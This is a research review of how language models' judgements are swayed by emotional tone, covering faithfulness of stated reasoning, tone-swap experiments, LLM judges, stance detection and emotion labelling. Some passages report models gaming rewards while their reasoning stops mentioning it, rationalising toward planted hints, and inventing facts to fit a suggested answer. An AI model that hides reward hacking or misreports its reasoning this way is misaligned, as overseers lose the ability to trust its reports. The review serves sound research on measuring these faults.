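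There were 10,276 such switches, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged the answer key most often (79.4%), and the professor (53.9%) and their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) much less often. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with lower rates, which Young gives as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, probably in part because the newer hints were more explicit and the coding more lenient.

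None of these hints was a change of tone. The nearest equivalent may be a cue without words, in which Young moved the target answer to the top of the list. It caused only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints. Tone is also harder for a model to point to than a professor, because it is spread over a whole text. I am cautious about assuming that models mention tone as often as they mention professors.

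The coding method also changes the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on the same 10,276 traces. A keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to count a hint only if the answer depended on it, found acknowledgement in 69.7%.

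For the professor hint, the keyword-and-panel method gave a rate of 97.3%, and Sonnet gave 53.9%. The keyword-and-panel method counted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet counted only 2 that the other method rejected. Most of the 883 traces evidently mentioned the professor, but Sonnet did not classify them as presenting the professor's view as a reason for the answer. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

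Anyone counting sentiment shortcuts would also have to choose between flagging every mention of kind messages and flagging only the answers that rely on them. The first method gives a far higher rate. Lee and colleagues use the second, stricter kind of rule, which seems right because even a careful reader of Dana's chat would mention the hearts.

The count also depends on which text the coder reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in both the reasoning trace and the final answer that a user sees. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, the words appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A researcher who saves only the final answer will miss many influences that are visible in the trace.

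### One-sided arguments

Multiple-choice questions about science are quite different from questions about whether someone felt supported. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, also planted opinions in questions without a right answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas and items from a survey of social attitudes. They compared six models' answers with and without written reasoning. The models followed the planted opinion more often on these questions than on factual ones.

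Asking for reasoning usually made the models less likely to follow the opinion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it more often on factual questions when it reasoned first. In some cases, the reasoning hid the opinion's influence. On factual questions, models made calculation errors or invented facts that led to the suggested answer. On open questions, they wrote one-sided arguments that left out trade-offs.

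One-sided reasoning is harder to catch than a wrong sum, because a reader may not notice a missing consideration. Tone didn't help to reveal it either, since a sentiment classifier found no clear difference between reasoning that the models wrote with a planted opinion in the prompt and reasoning that they wrote without one.

### Reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial, and models might be more faithful when nobody is trying to mislead them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. The right answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

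Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked to compare a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly reasoned about hemispheres and answered no. When asked the reverse, it argued in 126 of 200 attempts that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Each argument looks reasonable alone, so a coder who read only one would have had little reason to suspect it.

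The researchers used 4,834 pairs and asked each question ten times. They called a pair unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model tended towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors went the same way. By this test, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. These models are old now, and the low figures for the ones that reason at length are encouraging.

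Arcuschin and colleagues favour the explanation that a model settles on an answer and then produces an argument for it. In support, they found signs of a lean toward one answer in the models' internal activity before any reasoning began. But rewording a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, in which case the stated reasoning could be what really led to the answer.

They also found a kind of shortcut in solutions to hard maths problems. A model would reach a correct conclusion through a step that did not justify it, present the step as sound, and then call the same step illogical when the researchers asked about it separately. Coders of rationales for felt support would have no comparable independent check, because no rules of proof apply to what Dana felt.

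### Removing steps and editing pictures

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Park and Kim (2025) did this in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, using the same kind of images as Lee and colleagues. They kept 562 images on which four people clearly agreed, and tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

The models answered yes far too often. GPT-5 answered yes for 98.9% of the persuasive images, but only 51.0% of its yes answers were correct. Among images that people had rated unpersuasive, the odds of a yes from GPT-5 were about twice as high when the image showed an object from the message. This supports the coffee-machine story without relying on the model's rationales, although it's only a correlation.

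Park and Kim then had the models write rationales about these objects, and GPT-5 split each rationale into steps. The first step named the object, the second explained how it supported or undermined the message, and the last connected that explanation to the verdict. The researchers gave the rationales back to the models with one or two steps missing and asked for a new judgement. Removing any two steps changed at least a tenth of the answers in every model. Shuffling the steps changed only about 4–6% of answers, so the content mattered much more than the order.

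Accuracy rose in all four models when the researchers removed the first two steps and left only the link to the verdict. Removing only that link tended to lower accuracy. Park and Kim conclude that the models find relevant objects but fail to determine how much they should count for or against the message. This conclusion fits the shortcut well, but a simpler possibility is that the last step already contained a verdict, and the models followed it more closely when there was less other text.

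This experiment shows that a written rationale can influence a model's answer once the model reads it, but it can't show that the same reasoning produced the model's original answer.

Lee and colleagues came closer to that by editing the pictures. GPT-5 turned each rationale into an instruction to weaken the evidence the model had cited, and an image editor carried it out. If the coffee machine was the reason for a "yes", the model should become less confident once the machine is gone or less prominent. Confidence fell in 66.7% of cases on average, compared with 46.1% after random edits and 49.1% after visible edits that shouldn't have affected persuasiveness. The cited evidence therefore mattered more often than chance, but not reliably.

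After training, the models' rationales described the images better on average, but the details they cited were a poorer guide to what affected their answers. The share of rationales that fitted the images rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, while the share of cases in which editing the image lowered confidence fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to cite minor details along with the important ones. Some edits also failed, since people judged that only 74.9% of the edited images had shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction.

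### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning a shortcut it still takes. Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high training score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

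Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a run in which a penalty had access to the model's reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, hacking-related terms stayed about as frequent, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop.

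Anyone who counted only the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. Similarly, if a developer penalised a model for writing "the friends were kind, so she felt supported", the model might stop writing that sentence but still make the same judgement.

Lee and colleagues trained their models differently. The models imitated fuller rationales and were not penalised for mentioning details such as a coffee machine. Phi's judgements became more accurate, and the coded rate of shortcuts in its rationales fell by more than half. But its answers also became less sensitive to the evidence it cited, so the drop in shortcuts probably exaggerates how much its reasoning improved.

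### Stated and unstated shortcuts

A coded rate can be too low or too high. In another invented example, tone decides 40 of a model's 100 "yes" answers about felt support. If the model gives tone as its reason in 20 of those 40 answers and in 10 of the 60 it reached some other way, the coded rate is 30%. If it gives tone as its reason in 36 of the 40 and 20 of the 60, the coded rate is 56%. The true figure is 40% in both cases, and reading the rationales more carefully would not recover it.

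A stated shortcut is therefore worth testing by changing the input. If a model writes that Dana felt supported because her friends were kind, a researcher can replace the hearts with plain wording, keep the facts, and ask again. The test is just as worthwhile when the model writes only about what Dana wanted, because the hearts may still have swayed the answer.

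## Experiments that change the tone and keep the facts

Researchers have run experiments on thousands of texts that work like swapping the hearts in Dana's chat for plain wording. They prepare two versions of a text that differ in emotional tone and have a model judge both. If nothing else differs, the tone must have caused any systematic change in the judgement.

A model may change its answer when it reads the same text again, so an experiment has to separate the effect of a rewrite from chance. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) do this by sending each original text twice. They take the share of answers that stay the same on repetition and subtract the share that stay the same after a rewrite. The difference, which they call the excess, is the effect of the rewrite beyond chance. In their worked example, a model changes 10 of 100 answers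 by chance, and the rewrite alone would change 20. Chance reverses a few of those 20, so the researcher sees 26 changes instead of 30, and the excess is 16. The measure can therefore understate the effect of a rewrite, but it shouldn't exaggerate it.

A rewrite meant to change only the tone may also change relevant facts. Rewriting "we've got you" as "we saw your message", for example, removes an offer of help along with the warmth. *Framing Matters* (2026) criticises earlier work on framing in language models for mixing changes of presentation with changes of fact. The risk also depends on which model does the rewriting. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), several models added emotion to faulty arguments. The weakest model preserved the original reasoning in 74% of its rewrites, and the best model preserved it in all of them.

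### One added emotion

Adding only a word or two leaves less room for such accidents. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used 4,678 situations involving contested norms from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion and inserted them using a fixed pattern. It was instructed not to explain the emotions. One positive version read "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and the negative version began "Feeling sadness". Seven models then rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

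The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four. In one group, the speaker expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner. The claim is reasonable if it's their anniversary or the speaker's birthday, and unreasonable if his brother has just died or the speaker cheated on him. The researchers gave all four claims in a group the same emotions. They counted a reversal when an emotion changed whether the reasonable or the unreasonable pair had the higher average rating.

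| Model | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Groups reversed, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

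The shifts in the table come from the forum situations, and the reversals come from the claims. Qwen-3-8B, one of the two smallest models, had both of the largest shifts. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash hardly changed, and positive emotions slightly lowered Gemini's. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the small shifts in the strongest of them are some reason to expect small shifts in current models, which the study didn't include.

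The reversals are in one way more worrying than the shifts, because a uniform shift would have kept the claims in the same order. The emotions must therefore have affected some claims more than others. Negative emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, and anger lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings of reasonable claims by about two points.

But the 20% figure represents about 50 of roughly 250 groups, for one model and negative emotions only. It counts any change of order, including cases where the emotion happened to correct a ranking the model had originally got wrong. Saim and Jiang also don't report how often the order changes when a model rates the same claims twice.

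The rating prompt is a bigger concern because it included all three versions together, with an instruction to consider how much acceptability changes "with emotions added". A model may reasonably interpret that instruction to mean that the emotions should affect its ratings. Its ratings might change less if it were given only the sad version.

### Relief and remorse

Models generally rated an action higher when the narrator felt remorse and lower when the narrator felt relief, the opposite of what they would do if they treated positive feelings as good. Among situations where most people agree on the verdict, remorse raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by 1.79 points, and relief lowered Gemini-3-Flash's by 0.44. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies the narrator expected trouble and so knew the action was wrong, whereas a remorseful narrator admits the wrong and invites forgiveness.

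That explanation is plausible but untested. GPT-5.1 picked emotions to suit each situation, so remorse may have gone mostly to situations where regret matters a lot. When the researchers left out relief and remorse, the general pattern became stronger in every model. For example, Qwen-3-30B's average shift for negative emotions went from +0.15 to −0.38. The ratings seem to depend on both how pleasant an emotion is and what it implies about the narrator.

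It is hard to call every shift an error, because one of the four sentence patterns, "Out of [emotion]", gives the emotion as the motive. Most ethical traditions would allow a judge to treat cutting a daughter off from the internet out of compassion differently from doing it out of anger, so the added word changed a relevant fact even though the action stayed the same. "Feeling joy" is a cleaner test, although even joy may suggest that the narrator doesn't care who got hurt.

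Four people rated 100 of the forum situations for comparison. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four followed the models' usual pattern of rating actions higher with positive emotions and lower with negative ones. Most of the average rise with negative emotions came from one rater, whose ratings went up by 0.85, while the other three averaged almost no change.

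All four raters found actions more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse, as the models did. The raters differed most clearly from the small models, which rated actions much lower for negative emotions. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by an average of 0.12 with positive emotions, close to the human figure of 0.20. Four raters are too few to establish how people in general respond, especially when they disagree this much.

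### Judges that mark emotion down

Developers often use one language model, called an LLM judge, to score or compare the answers of others. The concept being judged is the quality of an answer, and researchers have tested whether emotional wording changes the verdict.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure that later studies built on, the robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after one answer is rewritten in a different tone. Judges compared pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, in which one answer was clearer and better organised. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep its content, length and conclusion.

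For the six judges in that study, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. The judges almost always repeated their verdicts on unchanged pairs, so the rewrites changed between 19% and 34% of verdicts beyond chance. Emotional wording generally made the judges less accurate when it was in the better answer and more accurate when it was in the worse one, which means they preferred plain wording. Cheerful wording did the least harm and fearful wording the most.

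Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 with two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The older judges often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The newer ones rarely did, but their reactions to emotional tone were no weaker.

The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Emotional tone was the strongest bias they found in these models. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Tone reversed even verdicts the models had been confident about, whereas a biasing cue usually changes only close decisions.

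A drop this large may not be due to tone alone. Both answers were correct, so the better one was preferable largely for its clarity, which an emotional rewrite can easily destroy. One angry version opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The instructions told judges to consider helpfulness and to ignore the order, the length and the assistants' names, but didn't tell them to ignore tone, so marking that answer down for rudeness seems a fair reading of the task.

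Another reason for doubt is that some rewrites changed nearly every LLM judge's verdict while others changed almost none. Differences between the texts accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts changed. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the texts where most verdicts changed may be hard for any model, or that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone. People would have to judge the same pairs to find out, and nobody has yet run that test.

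### Cheerful or neutral

In most measurements, judges favour neutral wording over cheerful wording. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible tone bias in the opposite direction, in which a judge gives better scores to positive, agreeable or empathic wording.

Gao and colleagues had six judges score single answers from 1 to 10, and they altered the answers in eleven ways, one of which was tone. Almost all of the altered answers scored lower than the originals. But the test could hardly have detected a preference for cheerful wording, because they had selected the 50 original answers for high scores. GPT-4o gave these an average of 9.12, which left little room for a cheerful tone to raise them.

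Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether LLM judges reward emotion. Using pairs of answers that people had already compared, they added emotional wording to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. They measured what share of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the change. The share was 3.0% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 5.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was much higher, 51.4%, for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging.

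These low figures for the stronger judges need not contradict the large effects that Ye and colleagues found. We would expect them if strong judges mark down emotional wording, because such judges do well when only the worse answer is emotional. Prometheus-7B evidently scores emotional wording higher. A test that puts emotional wording in only one of the two answers can therefore make a biased judge look robust.

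Zhou and colleagues took unusual care to check that their rewrites had not changed the quality of the answers. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro compare the answers in each rewritten pair and kept the pair only if the model's choice matched the original human preference. This left 397 of the 500 pairs for emotional tone. But the check also discards any pair whose tone misleads Gemini, so tone may be less persuasive in the remaining pairs, and the reported rates may be too low.

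Current evidence suggests that strong judges rate neutral wording above emotional wording, and that cheerful wording lowers an answer's rating less than sad, angry or fearful wording. The ranking of tones comes from the 2024 judges and may have changed since. Penalizing emotion in general is a different fault from a sentiment shortcut, because a judge that mistook positive wording for quality would rate cheerful answers above neutral ones, which these judges mostly don't do.

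### Emotion added to news

Truthfulness suits this kind of test better, because a false story stays false whatever its tone. Wan and colleagues, whose misinformation detectors lost most of their accuracy when they reversed the pairing of tone and truth, checked in several ways that their rewrites hadn't changed the facts. They measured how similar the old and new versions were in wording and meaning. They also tested detectors on rewritten items without any misleading pairing, and accuracy changed only slightly. In a human check, 91.2% of items kept their original truth or falsity. The remaining items are far too few to explain why BERT's accuracy fell to 9.1%.

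Other trained detectors did little better. DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type, fell from 80.2% to 19.2%. Three detectors designed to resist misleading cues ended up between 8.9% and 17.0%. The researchers then gave DeBERTa ordinary sentiment tests, a task they had never trained it to do. Training on news had improved its accuracy on these tests by up to 26.7%, which is good evidence that it had learned to recognise tone while being trained to recognise falsehood.

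Mistral, which the researchers prompted but did not train, fell from 53.9% to 51.9%, a smaller drop than Llama 3's. But Mistral also started so close to guessing that the drop is weak evidence about whether it ignores tone. The experiment does show that a detector will learn to rely on tone if its training data rewards it, even when tone has no bearing on the truth.

Other researchers have changed the tone of news stories only after the detectors were trained. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model made real stories sound negative and fake ones positive, on the theory that fake news is usually more negative. All the leading detectors in the study were vulnerable, but they accepted more fake stories as real after neutral rewrites than after positive or negative ones. The LLM judges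 also favored plain wording over cheerful wording. The detectors may have relied on sensational language to identify fake news, and a neutral rewrite removes that language.

### From an effect to a rate

These experiments show that emotional wording can cause a model to change its judgement, which rationales and correlations could only suggest. They are less informative about why, because the wording sometimes supplied a motive in the moral study and may have made good answers less clear in the studies of judges. Wan and colleagues come closest to isolating tone, but their largest effects are in detectors they had trained on a deliberately misleading pairing.

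None of the experiments varied whether a problem was solved. This would be harder to vary than tone, because the outcome is usually one of the facts. If nobody found the file in Dana's chat, her friends would also have helped her less, and she might well feel less supported. A researcher would need an ending that doesn't affect the concept being judged, such as a teacher postponing the presentation for reasons unrelated to her friends.

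The size of an effect in constructed texts is also not an error rate for ordinary ones. Suppose an experiment finds that adding warmth turns 30% of a model's correct "not supported" answers into "supported". In the invented collection of 200 conversations from earlier, 20 were warm although the person did not feel supported. If the same effect applied to those 20, warmth would cause 6 mistakes, or 3% of the collection. With 60 such conversations, it would cause 18, or 9%. Estimating the error rate therefore also requires counting the mismatch cases in ordinary conversations with reliable labels.

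Even the 30% might not hold in real chats. Saim and Jiang deliberately chose intense emotions, such as anger rather than annoyance, and put them into short descriptions of a single act. In a real chat, a few hearts scattered among dozens of messages about homework and lunch could have a much weaker effect. The effect could also be stronger if every message is warm and nothing else in the chat indicates how the person felt.

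## Labelled data in which sentiment and the target diverge

Ordinary collections of text already contain cases where the tone doesn't match the concept being judged, so researchers can look for sentiment shortcuts without rewriting texts and risking accidental changes to the facts. They take texts that people have labelled for the concept, sort them by tone, and compare a model's errors across the groups. But cheerful and angry texts differ in more than tone, so a higher error rate in one group doesn't by itself show that tone caused the errors.

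Most of this work concerns an author's stance towards a particular target, such as a politician or a policy. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy.

### Sad supporters and cheerful opponents

*Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020) gives examples of text whose sentiment differs from its stance. "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race" is negative in tone but supports Hillary Clinton. A tweet that calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat is also negative, but the person who wrote it agrees that climate change is a real concern. Another tweet cheerfully describes how much fun it is to have younger friends who are expecting babies, and ends with an anti-abortion hashtag.

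The sentiment of a tweet often differs from its stance on the target. Aldayel and Magdy analysed 4,063 tweets on five topics from a collection that Mohammad and colleagues had labelled for both stance and sentiment. They found a Cramér's V of only 0.12 between the two labels, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Of the tweets about atheism, 60% were positive but 63% opposed it, probably because many believers wrote warmly about their faith.

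Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, give a full breakdown of the collection.

| | Positive tone | Neutral tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the target | 10.0% | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Neither | 7.5% | 3.0% | 15.3% |
| Against the target | 13.8% | 1.5% | 34.2% |

A model that answered "for" when the tone was positive, "against" when negative and "neither" otherwise would get 47% of these tweets right. Answering "against" every time would get 49%. So a model that does well on this collection can't be relying on tone alone, though tone may still influence its answers.

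### A measure of bias

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B on these tweets and on two other collections. P-Stance contains tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and VAST contains texts on a wide range of topics. For each stance, the researchers calculated recall, the share of texts with that stance that the model labels correctly, and compared it across the three tones. The models tended to mislabel positive texts as "support" and negative ones as "against".

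The researchers also summarised the bias in one number. Within each sentiment group, they measured how far the recalls for the different stances spread around their average, and then averaged the three spreads:

Spread in a group = √(average of (recall for each stance − mean recall)²)

Bias = (spread for positive texts + spread for neutral texts + spread for negative texts) ÷ 3

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of supportive texts, 60% of neutral ones and 30% of opposed ones when the tone is positive. The mean is 60, the differences from it are 30, 0 and −30, and their squares average 600, so the spread is the square root of 600, or about 24.5. When the tone is negative, the model correctly classifies 30%, 60% and 90%, so the spread is again about 24.5. When the tone is neutral, it correctly classifies 60% of each, so the spread is 0. The bias is the average of the three spreads,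 about 16.3.

A second model might ignore tone but predict "for" too often, with recalls of 90%, 60% and 30% in all three groups. Its bias would be 24.5, higher than that of the first model, which tone does mislead. The measure therefore mixes sentiment shortcuts with any general tendency to predict one answer. Comparing recall for the same stance across tones is a better test. The first model correctly labels 90% of supporters who sound positive and 30% of those who sound negative, while the second correctly labels 90% of both.

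The results for each tone, from the simplest prompt, give some idea of how much this matters.

| Collection and model | Spread, positive texts | Spread, neutral texts | Spread, negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad's tweets, GPT-3.5 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| Mohammad's tweets, Llama 2 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 7.6 |
| P-Stance, GPT-3.5 | 33.8 | 23.5 | 13.9 |
| P-Stance, Llama 2 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
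| VAST, GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 30.0 |
| VAST, Llama 2 | 30.2 | 5.8 | 14.6 |

If tone were the main cause, the spread should be small for neutral texts. It is clearly small only for Llama 2 on VAST, and in three of the six rows it is larger for neutral texts than for negative ones. Positive texts have the largest spread in five rows. P-Stance has only two stances, so GPT-3.5's spread of 33.8 for positive tweets means that its recall for supporters and opponents differed by about 68 percentage points. Given the direction of the errors, it was probably missing most of the opponents whose tweets were positive. But the gap was still 47 points for neutral tweets.

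Li and colleagues, who later trained a second model to correct these errors, also found that higher bias went with lower accuracy scores (a correlation of −0.40). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because missing most texts of one stance both increases the spread and lowers the score.

### Other differences between the groups

A model can make many errors on positive tweets by opponents because of the tweets' topic rather than their tone. In Mohammad's collection, most tweets about atheism were positive and most opposed it, so a model that does poorly on atheism for any reason will show this pattern. GPT-3.5 scored 27.5 out of 100 on atheism, compared with 57 to 62 on the other four topics.

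Writing style may also explain some errors that seem to come from sentiment. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, sorted existing stance data by dialect and by how complex the writing was. Models wrongly associated simple writing with support for marijuana, and African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump. If angry texts also tend to be simpler, some of the errors found by sorting texts by tone will come from style. Comparing each text with a rewrite that changes only its tone avoids this problem.

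Cheerful opponents may also just be harder to recognise, since some of them are being sarcastic. Tone is fair evidence of stance when there is little else to go on, so even a careful reader will make more mistakes on people whose tone is misleading.

### Newer models and the neutral label

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) compares newer general-purpose models with Jev, a specialised decision model, on posts in conversations. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "favour" and "against" far less often than Jev, even with their reasoning switched off. Their rates of errors involving "neutral" were much closer to Jev's. The results aren't broken down by tone, but they suggest that current models seldom make the crude mistake of taking an angry supporter for an opponent.

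Tone may still matter when a model has to separate neutral posts from supportive ones. *PolitiSky24* (2025), which presents a collection of posts about American politics from the social network Bluesky, reports that its model systematically confused neutral reporting that contained positive wording with support. For example, a post saying that a candidate's speech drew loud applause may come from someone who dislikes the candidate.

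A 2026 competition on detecting stance in Arabic tweets had similar results. The organisers' paper, *StanceEval 2026* (2026), reports that smaller models trained on sentiment routinely mistook positive words for support and missed irony. The scoring also left out the "none" category, which encouraged guessing, and many teams' models came to predict a stance too often.

In *Thakaa at StanceEval-2026* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma-4-31B voted on the stance of tweets about women's empowerment. One tweet joked that in the era of women's empowerment "they will not do anything to you", and each model labelled it differently. The reference label was "none". The paper concludes that it is easier to recognise feeling in a text than to tell whether the author directs it at the target.

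Two-thirds of the human disagreements in the team's data were also between "none" and one of the other labels. Disagreements spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels would give the same share, because two of those pairs include "none", so this figure isn't evidence that the neutral boundary is especially hard for people too.

Tone can also come from text that the author didn't write. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) tested models that were given background on the target from Wikipedia or a web search. The background tended to make the models less accurate, and their answers often followed its stance and sentiment. Adding the text experimentally gives better evidence of cause than comparing existing groups, but it doesn't isolate tone, since a background passage that sounds hostile to a policy usually also contains arguments against it.

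### "Courageous" and "Monday"

A single word can mislead a model even about the tone of a text. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-3.5 called the sentence "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, explaining that the speaker was not looking forward to a new week of work or school. It also classified as positive a headline about "courageous" Americans resisting media pressure to be thin, on the grounds that courage is a good quality.

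Chen and colleagues then tested five models on about 20,000 texts from two collections that people had labelled neutral. GPT-4 Turbo did best overall but still classified 62.5% of the neutral texts in the first collection and 71.6% in the second as positive or negative. The worst error rates were over 90%. A small model trained on the first collection made this mistake on 27.3% of the neutral texts in that collection and 57.2% of those in the second.

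To find out which kinds of words went with these errors, the researchers grouped the neutral texts by their share of words from a category, such as work, leisure or family, and calculated the error rate in each group. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the share of work words correlated at 0.77 with the rate of wrongly negative labels. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the share of leisure words correlated at 0.74 with the rate of wrongly positive labels.

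To calculate these correlations, Chen and colleagues assigned each text the error rate of its whole group. This averages out most of the differences between individual texts, so a correlation of 0.77 doesn't mean that work words predict very well whether a model will misread a particular sentence. The researchers also acknowledge that correlation doesn't establish that the words caused the errors.

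The neutral labels are debatable too. Calling people courageous is praise, and many readers would guess that someone surprised by Monday isn't pleased about it. Much of the gap between the trained model and the others may come from learning how annotators in that collection used "neutral". The five models are also old, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest error rate on average, so current models may do better.

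The results raise a problem for the stance study, in which Li and colleagues used human sentiment labels for Mohammad's tweets but had GPT-4 label the tone of the texts in P-Stance and VAST. If GPT-4 labelled a text positive because of one word, GPT-3.5 may have labelled it supportive because of the same word. This shared mistake would make tone and stance errors look more closely linked than they are.

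### Relief, joy and gratitude

Stance datasets contain little evidence about how models treat signs that a problem has been solved. The closest evidence comes from a test of emotions, because people normally feel relief after a threat or worry has passed.

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 short scenes in which the same event pleases one person and upsets another. In one scene, a wedge jams a bedroom door. The daughter inside knows the door will stay shut and feels relief, while her mother in the hallway fears someone is forcing it. GPT-5.2 wrote the scenes without emotion words, and two people labelled what each character felt.

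The models chose from five positive emotions for the pleased character and five negative ones for the other, so every error was between emotions of the same valence. The table gives the results on the positive emotions for GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall score.

| Emotion | Scenes | Share the model found | Share of the model's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 221 | 95.9% | 42.2% |
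| Pride | 166 | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Excitement | 187 | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Gratitude | 225 | 36.4% | 95.3% |
| Joy | 201 | 19.9% | 74.1% |

These percentages imply that GPT-5.5 answered "relief" about 500 times, more than twice as often as the human labellers. It labelled most of the joy and gratitude it missed as relief. The other six models had the same problem. Their relief labels were right 38% to 50% of the time, and none of them found more than 43% of the gratitude or 41% of the joy.

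A resolution shortcut could explain this. A model might take a good outcome as evidence that somebody had been worried, and answer "relief" without checking the text for that worry. With the coming-out post, Qwen3 made the opposite error and discounted a real worry because of the happy ending.

But the categories also overlap. If a friend finds Dana's missing file, Dana may well feel both relieved and grateful, but the test allows only one answer. GPT-5.5 was nearly always right when it answered "gratitude", so it could evidently identify some clear cases. In many of the gratitude cases it missed, it may have detected the helper but still rated relief as the stronger feeling.

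Answering "relief" for a joy scene is better evidence of a shortcut, because the instructions for writing the scenes say that relief requires an earlier threat and that "without the threat, it is just joy". In one joy scene, Maya wins a store raffle and the runner-up argues with the staff. Nothing suggests that Maya had been worried, so a model that answered "relief" would have to invent the worry. Still, a shortcut is not the only possible explanation. Every scene pairs a pleased person with an upset one, which draws attention to what the pleased person escaped. The models' prompt also contained no definitions, so it did not specify how strictly to interpret "relief".

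Bommana and colleagues suggest that some emotions are easier because they are tied to more specific events. Fear requires a threat that is still present, whereas joy is a default positive reading that competes with all the other positive emotions. Their human labellers also agreed least about joy and most about fear. This helps explain why joy is hard, but not why the models chose relief so often, because models that defaulted to joy would have overused joy.

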